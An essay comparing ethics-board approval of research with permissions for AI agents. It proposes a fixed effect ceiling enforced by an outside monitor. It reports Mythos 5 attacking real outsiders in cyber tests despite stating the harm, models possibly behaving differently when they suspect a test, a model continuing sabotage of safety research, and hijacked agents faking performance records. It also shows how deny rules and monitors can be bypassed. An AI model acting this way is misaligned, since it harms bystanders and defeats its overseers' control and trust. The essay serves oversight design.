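# When an AI system's permissions should lapse as its capabilities change

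## How research studies are approved and how AI agents are given permissions

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions through tools such as an email account, a code repository or a payments system. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools, and runs the loop in which the model acts. Before an agent can do anything of consequence, a person or organisation must decide to allow it. That decision, with its conditions, is a grant, and the grant's scope is the resources and kinds of action it covers.

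People usually grant an AI agent permissions once, based on evidence about one model doing one job. Those permissions stay in force when the supplier releases a newer model, a colleague connects another tool, or the job grows. Somebody then has to work out whether the original decision still covers what is running. Ethics boards, the committees that approve and oversee research on people, face a similar difficulty because they approve a study based on a written plan, and the plan changes while the study runs. They have developed procedures for this over several decades, so they are a reasonable place to look for ideas about agents.

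### The life of a study before an ethics board

In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Most of its duties come from the Common Rule, a regulation that covers research involving people when a federal agency conducts or funds it. Some kinds of study are exempt.

A study begins with a protocol, a written plan of whom the researchers will recruit, what they will do and how they will handle the data. The investigator, who leads the study and is responsible for it, submits the protocol and consent forms to the board. According to *Lesson 4* of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) training for researchers, recruitment cannot start until the board has approved the study, and the most common cause of delay is an incomplete submission.

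The board judges the protocol against a fixed list of criteria in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The design must be sound and minimize risks to participants. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge sought. Investigators must select participants fairly and, unless the board waives the requirement, obtain and document their informed consent. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for safety monitoring and privacy. A study that recruits people vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, needs extra safeguards. The board should decide only whether the plan, carried out as written, is acceptable for the people who will take part, and should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy.

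To review a study, a full board needs a majority of its members present, including at least one nonscientist. It can approve the study, require changes or refuse it, and approval needs the votes of a majority of those present. The chair, or one or more experienced members, can instead review some low-risk studies and minor changes to approved ones. These reviewers apply the same criteria, but only the full board can refuse a study.

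The regulation defines approval as the board's determination that the research may go ahead at an institution, within the constraints that the board and other rules impose. Approval therefore applies to the research and does not give the investigator a general licence to run studies.

Oversight continues after the study begins. An investigator who wants to change something submits an amendment and waits for the board's agreement, except in an emergency. The board also periodically reassesses whether the whole study still meets the criteria. This is called continuing review, and it happens at least once a year for most studies that went to a full board. Some changes and new findings call for reconsent, which means asking participants to consent again. Unanticipated problems that involve risk are reported to the board promptly. The board can suspend or terminate approval if the investigators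 depart from its requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. The Common Rule has no section on closing a study, but continuing review generally stops once only data analysis or the collection of follow-up data from ordinary care remains. The institution keeps the records for at least three years after the research is complete.

### The ways an agent holds permission

An agent's permissions usually sit in several places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from a human user, through the organisation that deploys the agent, to the agent, its sub-agents and the tool that carries out the action. The deploying organisation chooses the model and the tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials. Its approval to deploy can be anything from a signed risk assessment to a manager's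 reply to an email.

Microsoft's system for registering agents, Entra Agent ID, implements part of that approval in software. Each agent has its own identity in the organisation's directory, created from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and new agents can inherit permissions from it. Every agent also needs at least one sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its access and retention. Owners, not sponsors, have technical administrative access and handle setup and credentials.

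Many services issue credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application access part of someone's account without holding the password. In Google's version, a developer registers the application and receives a client ID. The application then requests one or more scopes, the user logs in and consents, and Google's server returns an access token. The token works only for the operations and resources in its scope, so a token for the user's calendar does not give access to the user's contacts. Where no user is involved, the application can have its own service account, and nobody has to consent.

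Access tokens expire, but an application can use a refresh token to get new ones without asking the user again. How long this can continue depends on the service. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the body that writes internet standards, points out that OAuth 2.0 doesn't specify whether refresh tokens expire and describes them only as typically long-lasting. The draft would let a service announce how long the user's authorization lasts and how long an application may hold a refresh token without using it. If these limits are ten days and seven days, an application that uses its token on day 2 has eight days of authorization left. If it first tries to use the token on day 8, the token has already expired, even though the user's authorization has two days left.

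Access can also end because of events in the account. Google revokes an application's access to a user's mail when the user changes the password (*Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*), and administrators of Google's cloud service can make users log in again after a session of between 1 and 24 hours. The triggers are therefore elapsed time, disuse and account security, and do not include a new model inside the application. The client ID identifies the application, and a developer can replace the model behind it while the ID, scopes and tokens stay the same. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue more broadly in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once a server has issued it and cannot adapt to changed circumstances. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid token also does not show that the agent has authority for a particular request.

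The most casual kind of permission is the stored "always allow" choice. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before it runs most shell commands that could change something. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in the project's code repository that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure permissions*, gave the duration as "Permanently per project directory and command". Permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session.

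Permission rules and the choice of model are separate settings. Anthropic's *Model configuration* includes a sample settings file with a rule that allows one command and a line that selects the model `opus`, an alias that the supplier can point at a newer model. When Anthropic published its older page, *Available models*, `opus` meant Opus 4.1. In *Model configuration*, it means Opus 5.5 for customers who use Anthropic's own service. A developer who saved these settings when `opus` meant Opus 4.1 and never changed them would have the same permission but a different model.

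The alternative is to pin the model to a fixed release, but a setting that looks exact may still allow a different model. Anthropic notes that when administrators restrict which models users may select, the entry `claude-fable-5` permits both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Some users had saved `claude-fable-5` as their own model, and a Claude Code update changed it to the alias `fable`, which normally selects Fable 5.1. The update showed a short notice once at startup and left the values in project and organisation settings unchanged. If an administrator changes the default model for a whole organisation, Anthropic also replaces users' own selections.

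Claude Code has some ways to tie permissions to the model. An organisation can install a check that runs before a requested model switch and can block it. Users can also write rules that deny an action, or require a prompt, based on the model a sub-agent would use. According to Anthropic, rules that allow an action cannot refer to the model in this way, so a user can forbid sub-agents on a named model but cannot limit an allow rule to one model.

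Permission rules that are the same for every model have an advantage. The harness enforces them, so a new model faces the same limits as the old one, whatever it has learned to attempt. But the limits are often looser than they look. A rule that allows `devbox run` with any ending also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes files. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says that such a blocking rule covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary. Its protection therefore depends partly on how a model usually writes commands, and a new model may write them differently.

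### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

Approvals of research studies and AI agents both rely on descriptions. A review board reads a description of a study and decides whether to approve it. A company about to deploy an agent relies on a description of the job, perhaps some test results, and a judgement that the risk is worth taking. Later events can make either description false while the approval remains on file.

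Under the Common Rule, a review board approves research as described. Except in emergencies, an investigator who changes the procedures without going back to the board is acting outside the approval. Boards must also have a procedure for deciding which studies need someone other than the investigators to confirm that no material change has occurred since the last review. A change is material if it could alter the judgement on which the approval rests. Permissions for AI agents mostly aren't tied to a description of what was approved. A token is tied to an application and an account, and a saved rule to a command and a repository, so both can remain valid after the kind of change that would require a study to go back to its board.

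The comparison is weaker on who is responsible for a change. A study has an investigator who knows the plan, decides when to change it and must report proposed changes. A change to an agent may start with the model's supplier, who has never seen the grant, and the people who gave the grant may get only a one-line notice on a screen, or none. The sponsor in Microsoft's system is the closest equivalent to an investigator. But being accountable for an agent's purpose is less demanding than having to report each change in advance, and a sponsor without technical access has to rely on someone else to learn that the model is new.

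Boards also have a different purpose, which is to protect the people who take part in research. The investigator's powers are incidental. A grant to an agent is much closer to a licence. It lets a particular system use particular powers, and the organisation that issues it often expects to profit from the work. The Common Rule bars board members with a conflicting interest from taking part in a review, except to provide information, whereas the manager who approves an agent may be the person whose workload it will cut. Customers and suppliers whose messages the agent reads may never have consented. An organisation can adopt the boards' procedures for handling change fairly easily, but those procedures do not carry the moral weight of a participant's consent.

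AI agents and their tools change too fast for a committee to examine every change. When a study needs full-board review, the board normally repeats it at least once a year. Between versions 2.1.257 and 2.1.293 of Claude Code, Anthropic added support for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Organisations that borrow from ethics boards will therefore have to let software handle much of the review.

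### An invoice agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads supplier email, matches invoices to orders and schedules payments of up to $2,000 each. It handles about 200 payments a week, so it could pay out at most about $400,000 in a normal week. The company approved the agent on 1 March, running on a pinned version of the model, after it made no wrong payments in a test on 300 invoices.

This is decent but limited evidence. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent invoices would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So a rate much above 1% is unlikely, if the test invoices resembled the real ones. But a 1% rate would still mean two wrong payments a week. The test also covered only one model, in one harness, on the kinds of invoice the company happened to include.

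Pinning protects the company from an unannounced change of model for as long as the supplier keeps the pinned release available. Suppliers retire models, and Claude Code, for example, warns users when they request a model that has a retirement date.

Besides the approval of 1 March, the agent holds a token for the mailbox, an account on the payments system with the $2,000 limit, and a saved rule that lets it run the matching script without asking. Only the approval is tied to the model the company tested. If someone in the finance team selects a newer model, the token will still open the mailbox, the payments system will still accept instructions up to $2,000, and the agent will still be able to run the script without asking.

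## Why an approval can stop holding when the system changes

If the finance team selects a newer model for the invoice agent, the approval of 1 March gives no guidance on whether that is acceptable. The change may be harmless, but the approval depended on the company's tests, the agreement of the manager who signed it, and perhaps the old model's inability to do much damage. A new model can undermine any one of these without affecting the others.

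### What the tests covered

The result of the company's invoice test remains true after the model changes, but it describes a different agent from the current one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the system as it is now. Under this scheme, evidence must be both valid and applicable before it can support an agent's authority, and a changed agent does not keep its authority merely because its identity is the same.

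Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed. Shajari describes a trading agent that a firm has evaluated under assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption could make those assumptions false overnight, even if the agent's model, strategy and credentials stayed the same. The firm might then cut the agent's position limits or require a person to approve its trades. Something similar would happen with the invoice agent if the company bought a foreign business and began receiving invoices in a second currency.

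This argument applies only to changes that are likely to affect the agent's behaviour. Otherwise every approval would end within a day, because this week's invoices are not the ones in the test, and even correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions changes the agent. The argument also gives no reason to expect a new model to be worse. A new model from the same supplier, in the same harness, will probably handle most invoices as the old one did. But the company can no longer say that an error rate much above 1% is unlikely, because that calculation assumed that one agent had processed all 300 invoices, and the new agent has processed none.

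An approver can plan for system changes by stating in advance which later systems a conclusion covers. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, presents the extension to future models as a separate claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

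### How updates have changed behaviour

A model update can change behaviour in ways that the supplier's own checks miss. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery, and the company went ahead. For a few days, anyone who relied on GPT-4o in ChatGPT to criticise a draft or check a plan got worse criticism, although the model's name had not changed.

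The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target but made it possible to attack outsiders too. The table shows how often each model attempted to attack an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

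| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

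The rate rose with each release of OpenAI's models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for later models.

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may act differently when it takes the setting to be real. The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The later ones often suspected that they were in a test of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to renew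 an approval, because rerunning the tests is the obvious remedy for out-of-date results and may leave the same doubt.

A new release can also be better in some respects and worse in others. In AISI's tests of whether models would undermine safety research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview refused to help with safety work substantially less often than earlier models and never began sabotage spontaneously. But it continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

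### Whether the person who agreed would still agree

People who act on behalf of others also meet situations that nobody planned for, and the law has rules for when their authority ends. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law, the actual authority a principal gives an agent can end at a point the two have agreed on, such as a date. It can also end when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the agent's acting.

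Suppose a landowner authorises someone to sell a field for $50,000, and that person then learns there is oil under it. The authority to sell at that price has probably ended, even though the landowner has said nothing and may not know about the oil.

This applies to AI only by analogy, because a comment in the same Restatement treats computer programs as their users' tools, which cannot be legal agents. The reasoning is still useful because the manager approved a particular arrangement on 1 March, and enough changes can turn it into one the manager would have refused. If the AI agent now negotiates discounts with suppliers as well as paying them, the company has reason to doubt that the manager's signature covers this, even if the agent's work has been faultless.

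The rule fits a new model less well, because human agents learn new skills and change their habits, but nobody replaces them overnight with a different person of the same name. Switching models is closer to delegation, in which an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has the authority to do so. By that standard, a finance clerk who selects a new model has appointed a new agent, and the company should ask whether the clerk had the authority to do so.

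A bigger difficulty is that section 3.09 relies on the agent to notice. Shajari writes that human agents have reasons to do so, namely professional obligations, supervision and the risk of losing money or a job, but that AI agents do not respond to these as people do. AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 show how badly an AI agent can do at this. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the model's work up to a key point in the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 added. When the researchers also included an explicit statement not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

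The clearly invalid reasons Mythos 5 gave all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. A company therefore can't rely on the agent to recognise that its authority has ended, even if it answers correctly when asked. A person, or software outside the agent's control, has to make that judgement.

An agent can also have apparent authority, which arises when something the principal has said or done leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If the company has let the invoice agent confirm payment terms by email since March, a supplier has good reason to trust the next confirmation. The supplier may be able to hold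 the company to it even if the company's own records show that the approval lapsed the week before.

Online services face much the same problem. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes an AI agent that operates a user's account as the user's representative, with the user's existing privileges. The service may receive only a valid login, with no sign that an internal approval has lapsed. So a lapse protects the company only if the agent's credentials stop working and the outsiders who rely on the agent find out that its approval has lapsed.

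### Permissions that depended on the agent's limits

Organisations sometimes leave a permission in place because the agent can't do much with it. Suppose the invoice agent's account on the payments system also lets it edit suppliers' bank details. The company kept this permission because the old model could never get through the confirmation screens, but nobody recorded this reason. A newer model that can get through the screens has the same permissions and may pass the same 300-invoice test, but the company's reason for keeping the permission no longer holds.

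An AI system's capabilities can rise fast enough that an ordinary approval stops holding before it expires. In May 2026, about a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated network exercise that no model had completed before.

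In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not establish a limit. METR still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But when a limit is hard to find, a company can't easily confirm that a newer model is still incapable of something its approval depends on it being unable to do.

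METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a safety judgement can depend on what a model cannot do. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence indicated that the model was incapable of such work in key fields. By November, METR was reviewing the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

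In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked at a different danger, that a model would act against its developers' intentions where the stakes are high. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from that report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so it is weak evidence about any particular safeguard. Still, if capabilities rise, the main reason for judging the risk low weakens, and that judgement would need other support.

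Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports.

A newer model that can do more harm won't necessarily do it, but the permission then depends on the model's restraint, and the company needs evidence of that restraint. In AISI's comparison, GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, so on that figure alone it looks as safe as Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, while Opus 5.5's mostly cited scope or harm. Järviniemi and colleagues treat these reasons as indicative only, since many runs mixed several. They suggest that reliance on practical barriers might partly explain why attack rates rose in the more capable models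 that followed GPT-5.5. An approver who assumed from GPT-5.5's record that its two successors would not attempt attacks either would have been wrong about both.

### When the newer model is better

Newer models are often more reliable, so a rule that ends approvals automatically can keep a worse model in use. A company that had approved Mythos 5 and required review of any new model would have kept using the worst performer in AISI's comparison, with a rate of 60%, while models with rates of 1% or less waited for review. Even if test awareness explains part of that gap, the company would have had little reason to stay with Mythos 5.

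For the invoice agent, the cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Say the old model gets 1% of its 200 weekly payments wrong and the new one would get 0.25% wrong. Each week of delay then adds 1.5 wrong payments, or six over a four-week review. If every one is at the $2,000 limit and the company recovers nothing, the delay costs $12,000. But the new model might also do something nobody foresaw. If the worst case is losing a full week's payments, $400,000, the review is worth the delay when it has at least a 3% chance of preventing that loss. A two-day review would cost about $860 in extra errors, so a chance of about 0.2% would be enough to justify it.

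*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) partly answers the objection by distinguishing competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what its harness makes possible, such as writing to a file or deploying code. Authority is what the surrounding system lets it do on the user's behalf. Better performance is evidence of competence, but it does not show that the agent will resist malicious instructions hidden in an email, or that a new tool has the same effects as the one it replaced. Zhang and Zhang add that test results and task histories often come from the same session that would benefit from wider authority, which gives the agent partial control over its own privileges.

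So if the new model makes fewer matching errors, the company has a good reason to let it do the old model's job, but no reason yet to raise the payment limit to $10,000.

The distinction helps less when the company swaps the model and leaves every permission unchanged. Nobody is asking for more authority, and keeping the old model protects the company only if the new one might do harm within the existing limits. The bank-details permission is such a case, because the new model's extra competence is itself the danger. Where the company can find no such case, the objection is largely right. Zhang and Zhang accept much of this. They do not ask for a new approval after every model update, and in their scheme the grant lists the changes after which it stays valid.

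The objection also means that a reviewer should compare the replacement with the model now in use, including its known faults. Sometimes those faults are bad enough that waiting is riskier than switching before the review. A company running Mythos 5 when AISI published its findings in October would have had good reason to switch the same day, with a lower payment limit until someone had reviewed the replacement.

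## Writing a permission that states what it depends on

The company's approval of 1 March consists of a signature and a test report. Neither shows whether the approval covers a newer model, a second currency or a larger job. To answer that, someone has to know what the manager was relying on. That is much easier to record on the day of the approval than later, when the manager may have forgotten it or left.

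Ethics boards use the protocol to record what an approval depends on, but stored permissions for agents usually contain far less. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight production coding agents store a user's approval. Some records contained little more than a tool's name or the opening words of a command.

Stricter designs record more about the action but still little about the agent. *Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token that ties an approval to a single tool call through seven fields: the principal, the agent's ID, the session, the tool, a digest of the call's arguments (a short fingerprint that changes whenever they do), the scope and an expiry time. Surapani and colleagues use a similar list that also includes the chain of people and agents through which the authority passed and a record of where the information behind the request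 came from. Either list would reveal whether an agent had changed the amount of an approved payment. But neither has a field for the model or the evidence that the agent could do the job.

### What to record

A useful permission identifies both the model and the harness that the company approved. Zhang and Zhang count the two together as what a user authorises, because instructions, memory and tools also determine what the agent does.

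The grant should also describe the task and the stage it has reached. A coding agent that moves from testing code to publishing it may keep the same model and tools, but its mistakes now reach other people.

The scope needs more detail than a list of tools. In Shajari's scheme for a trading agent, it covers the permitted actions, the accounts and instruments they apply to, and the value limits. It also covers how independently the agent may act, whether it may delegate, when it needs a person's approval, and whether it may trade with real money or only in simulation.

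The next items to record are the evidence the approver relied on and the assumptions behind the decision. Assumptions are easy to leave out because they seem obvious at the time. One written sentence explaining why the invoice agent kept its access to suppliers' bank details would have warned whoever installed the next model.

The grant also needs an owner, an expiry date and a list of changes that do not end it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by the accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. By that definition, if nobody can say who would answer for the invoice agent's mistakes, the company has not decided how much autonomy to allow.

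### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang show how such a grant could work in software. They ask whether anything relevant to the grant has changed, how much the agent may do now if the grant still holds, and how much it could ever be allowed to do. The approver sets the outer limit in advance and decides which changes matter. The agent's permissions can then vary over time within that limit.

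The outer limit is the effect ceiling, written B. It is the set of all effects the agent may have on the outside world under the grant, such as scheduling a payment of up to $2,000 from a particular account. Only a new grant can replace B.

The agent's active authority is the part of B that it may use at present. A monitor, which is software outside the agent's control, checks each action that could have one of these effects. When the system proposes a new level of authority, the monitor applies one formula:

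active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The monitor always accepts a reduction in the system's powers. An increase, or an exchange of one power for another, must also meet a condition about evidence that the approver wrote into the grant.

Suppose the invoice agent's active limit is $500 a payment and its ceiling is $2,000. After a good month, the system requests permission to make payments of up to $5,000 and to edit bank details. Even if the evidence condition holds, its permission can expand only to payments of up to $2,000, because the ceiling excludes larger payments and changes to bank details.

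The transition envelope is the list of changes under which the grant can remain in force. If any change since the approval falls outside it, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if everything the agent is trying to do lies within B.

If the finance team selects a newer model and the envelope does not allow for that, the agent must stop, even though it would have paid the same suppliers the same amounts. If the approved agent instead attempts a $3,000 payment, the monitor refuses it and the grant continues. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, similarly calls for evaluations to test separately whether a grant survived and whether the agent's effects stayed contained.

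Suspending an agent can be justified even when it is keeping within its limits, because the ceiling only limits the damage. The invoice agent could still make up to $400,000 of bad payments in a normal week, and the company accepted that exposure because of its evidence about one particular agent. If the ceiling is so low that the company would accept any agent under it, suspension would be excessive, and the envelope can allow every change of model. This might be true of an agent that drafts replies for a person to send.

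The envelope has to stay fixed for as long as the grant lasts. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up some authority, a change that was acceptable when it happened could later end the grant. Zhang and Zhang group changes into six overlapping classes, ranging from a new tool to a weakened safeguard, because a list of every possible change would be endless.

Permitted changes can still add up to something that the approver would have refused. For example, the envelope might allow an agent to install a software package and later edit a configuration file, but the two changes together might open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this the main problem their model leaves open. As a precaution, they have the monitor work out, before each action, what the agent could now bring about. No program can calculate this exactly for an agent that can run arbitrary code, so the monitor has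 to overestimate and will sometimes stop harmless work.

### What the ceiling guarantees

The central result is a non-amplification theorem. Under certain assumptions, no change to an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. For an action under a single grant, the proof is a chain in which ⊆ means "lies within":

real effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ B

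The first link is the assumption that the request covers everything the action will actually do. The second holds because the monitor admits an action only if the request lies within the agent's active authority. The third follows from the formula above, since the overlap of any set with B lies within B. If every protected action goes through the monitor, the chain applies to all of them.

The proof never mentions how capable or well behaved the model is. A new model, a corrupted memory or a malicious instruction can therefore break the guarantee only by breaking one of its assumptions. For the invoice agent, these are as follows:

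- **Every protected action goes through the monitor.** If the agent can also reach the bank's website through a browser, a limit in the payments system will not contain it.
- **Requests cover real effects.** If an updated payment tool tries again after a timeout, a request to pay once may pay twice.
- **Delegation only narrows authority.** A sub-agent that checks invoices must not receive the power to pay them unless its parent has that power and the subtask needs it.
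- **The monitor is outside the agent's control.** A spending limit means little if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

The fuller version of the theorem also requires each action to fall wholly under one grant. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow permissions to do something that neither approver had in mind.

Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the monitor's information about the agent is out of date. A grant lets a coding agent edit files and run tests but gives it no network access. The harness then loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent runs a test that sends its output to an outside server, the monitor approves the request because the grant allows running tests. The monitor will make the same mistake every time the agent repeats this.

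Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers individual effects but not the flow of information between them. The invoice agent is allowed to read suppliers' email and write a reference line on each payment. It could copy one supplier's prices into a reference that a competitor will read, and both steps would be within B. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is doing what the company wanted, and it would still hold if the agent spent a week paying the wrong suppliers.

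For that reason, the company should choose carefully what goes into B. Restricting payments to suppliers already on file would leave the weekly maximum unchanged, but any money sent in error would go to firms the company knows and can ask for a refund.

The paper is a formalisation and reports no measurements from deployed systems. Zhang and Zhang propose experiments that would record how often grants persist after a change, how often the agent's effects then exceed the original limits, how often harmless changes cause a suspension, and how often users have to approve again. The argument for separating the ceiling from the envelope is sound, but without these figures nobody knows how much inconvenience the separation would cause.

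### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

Many schemes give agents more freedom when they perform well. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that run large computer networks, promotes them based partly on how often people override their decisions. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents. At the highest level, agents can merge and deploy code unattended. Both designs also demote agents automatically, and in *Soei* this can happen when a model upgrade worsens an agent's results.

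Zhang and Zhang object to letting a record that the agent helped produce move the ceiling, but not to gradual trust beneath it. Suppose the invoice agent's limit rises from $500 to $2,000 once it has reported 100 correct payments. An agent taken over by a malicious email can falsely report 100 correct payments, so the company's effective limit against such an agent is $2,000 from the first day. If the scheme continued to $50,000 in the same way, the effective limit would be $50,000.

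With a fixed ceiling, a false record can raise the agent's active authority no higher than B, which the approver has already accepted. Below the ceiling, the company can therefore use fairly weak evidence, such as the agent's own error counts, to reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes.

If the company wants the $500 limit to hold against a hijacked agent too, the increase must depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside audit, a person's signature, a date, or a test that the agent cannot run on itself. For example, a clerk could compare 50 payments with the bank statement and sign before the limit rises. The signature only helps if the clerk actually checks the statement. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) has a similar rule for each of an agent's skills. Promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic.

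Active authority also tends to grow over time, because nothing forces the system to give up a power it has once justified. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any power that the agent has not used within a set number of steps. This reduces the company's exposure on an ordinary day but does not improve the guarantee, since the agent can regain the power in the same way as before.

A company can still raise an agent's spending limit after a good year, as it would for a human clerk. The manager can read the agent's record, decide that it is convincing and issue a new grant with a ceiling of $10,000. The rule only prevents the record from raising the limit automatically. The manager's review is worthwhile because a year of payments under $2,000 may be weak evidence of how the agent would handle $10,000 invoices, which could involve part deliveries or negotiated terms that it has never seen.

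The manager still has to choose B, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for doing so. A low ceiling interrupts useful work. A manager who wants to avoid being asked again will be tempted to set a high one, but then the theorem guarantees very little.

### What to tie the approval to

The ceiling and envelope are one way to decide what should end an approval. Zhang and Zhang compare them with simpler rules, all of which are easier to set up.

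| Rule | What ends or reopens the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access for the whole session | Only the end of the session | A changed agent inherits everything |
| Approval of every action | Each new action | Constant interruption |
| Exact fingerprint of the system | Any change at all | Stops harmless changes |
| Fixed tool list | A change to the listed tools | Misses changes of model, memory, phase or safeguards |
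| Autonomy earned by performance | Results good or bad enough to change the level | No fixed limit, unless the levels stop below one |
| Ceiling and envelope | A change outside the envelope | Someone has to write both well |

Listing tools by name is also unreliable, because the code behind a name can change. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that an approval should therefore apply only to the particular implementation that someone examined. A fingerprint of the code can confirm that it has not changed, but cannot show whether it is harmful. If a model runs on the supplier's computers, the company using it may be unable to get even a fingerprint. The company can record the name of the pinned release, but it may have no way to detect a change that the supplier does not announce.

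Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured the trade-off for software. Approval for a deployment often covers a single file, but the deployment also reads other files that determine what it does. Hossen traced by hand which files each approved operation in 20 public code repositories was set up to read, then went through 5,251 commits (recorded changes) and found that 542 altered at least one of those files. The table shows what would have happened to a standing approval under four rules.

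| Approval tied to | Commits that would end it | Relevant commits it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the operation reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

An approval tied to one file misses more than half of the changes that matter. Tying it to the whole repository catches them all, but ends the approval unnecessarily 4,709 times. The intermediate rule, which uses Hossen's traced list of files, requires a new approval at about one commit in ten. It misses nothing here by definition, because the same list determines which commits count as relevant.

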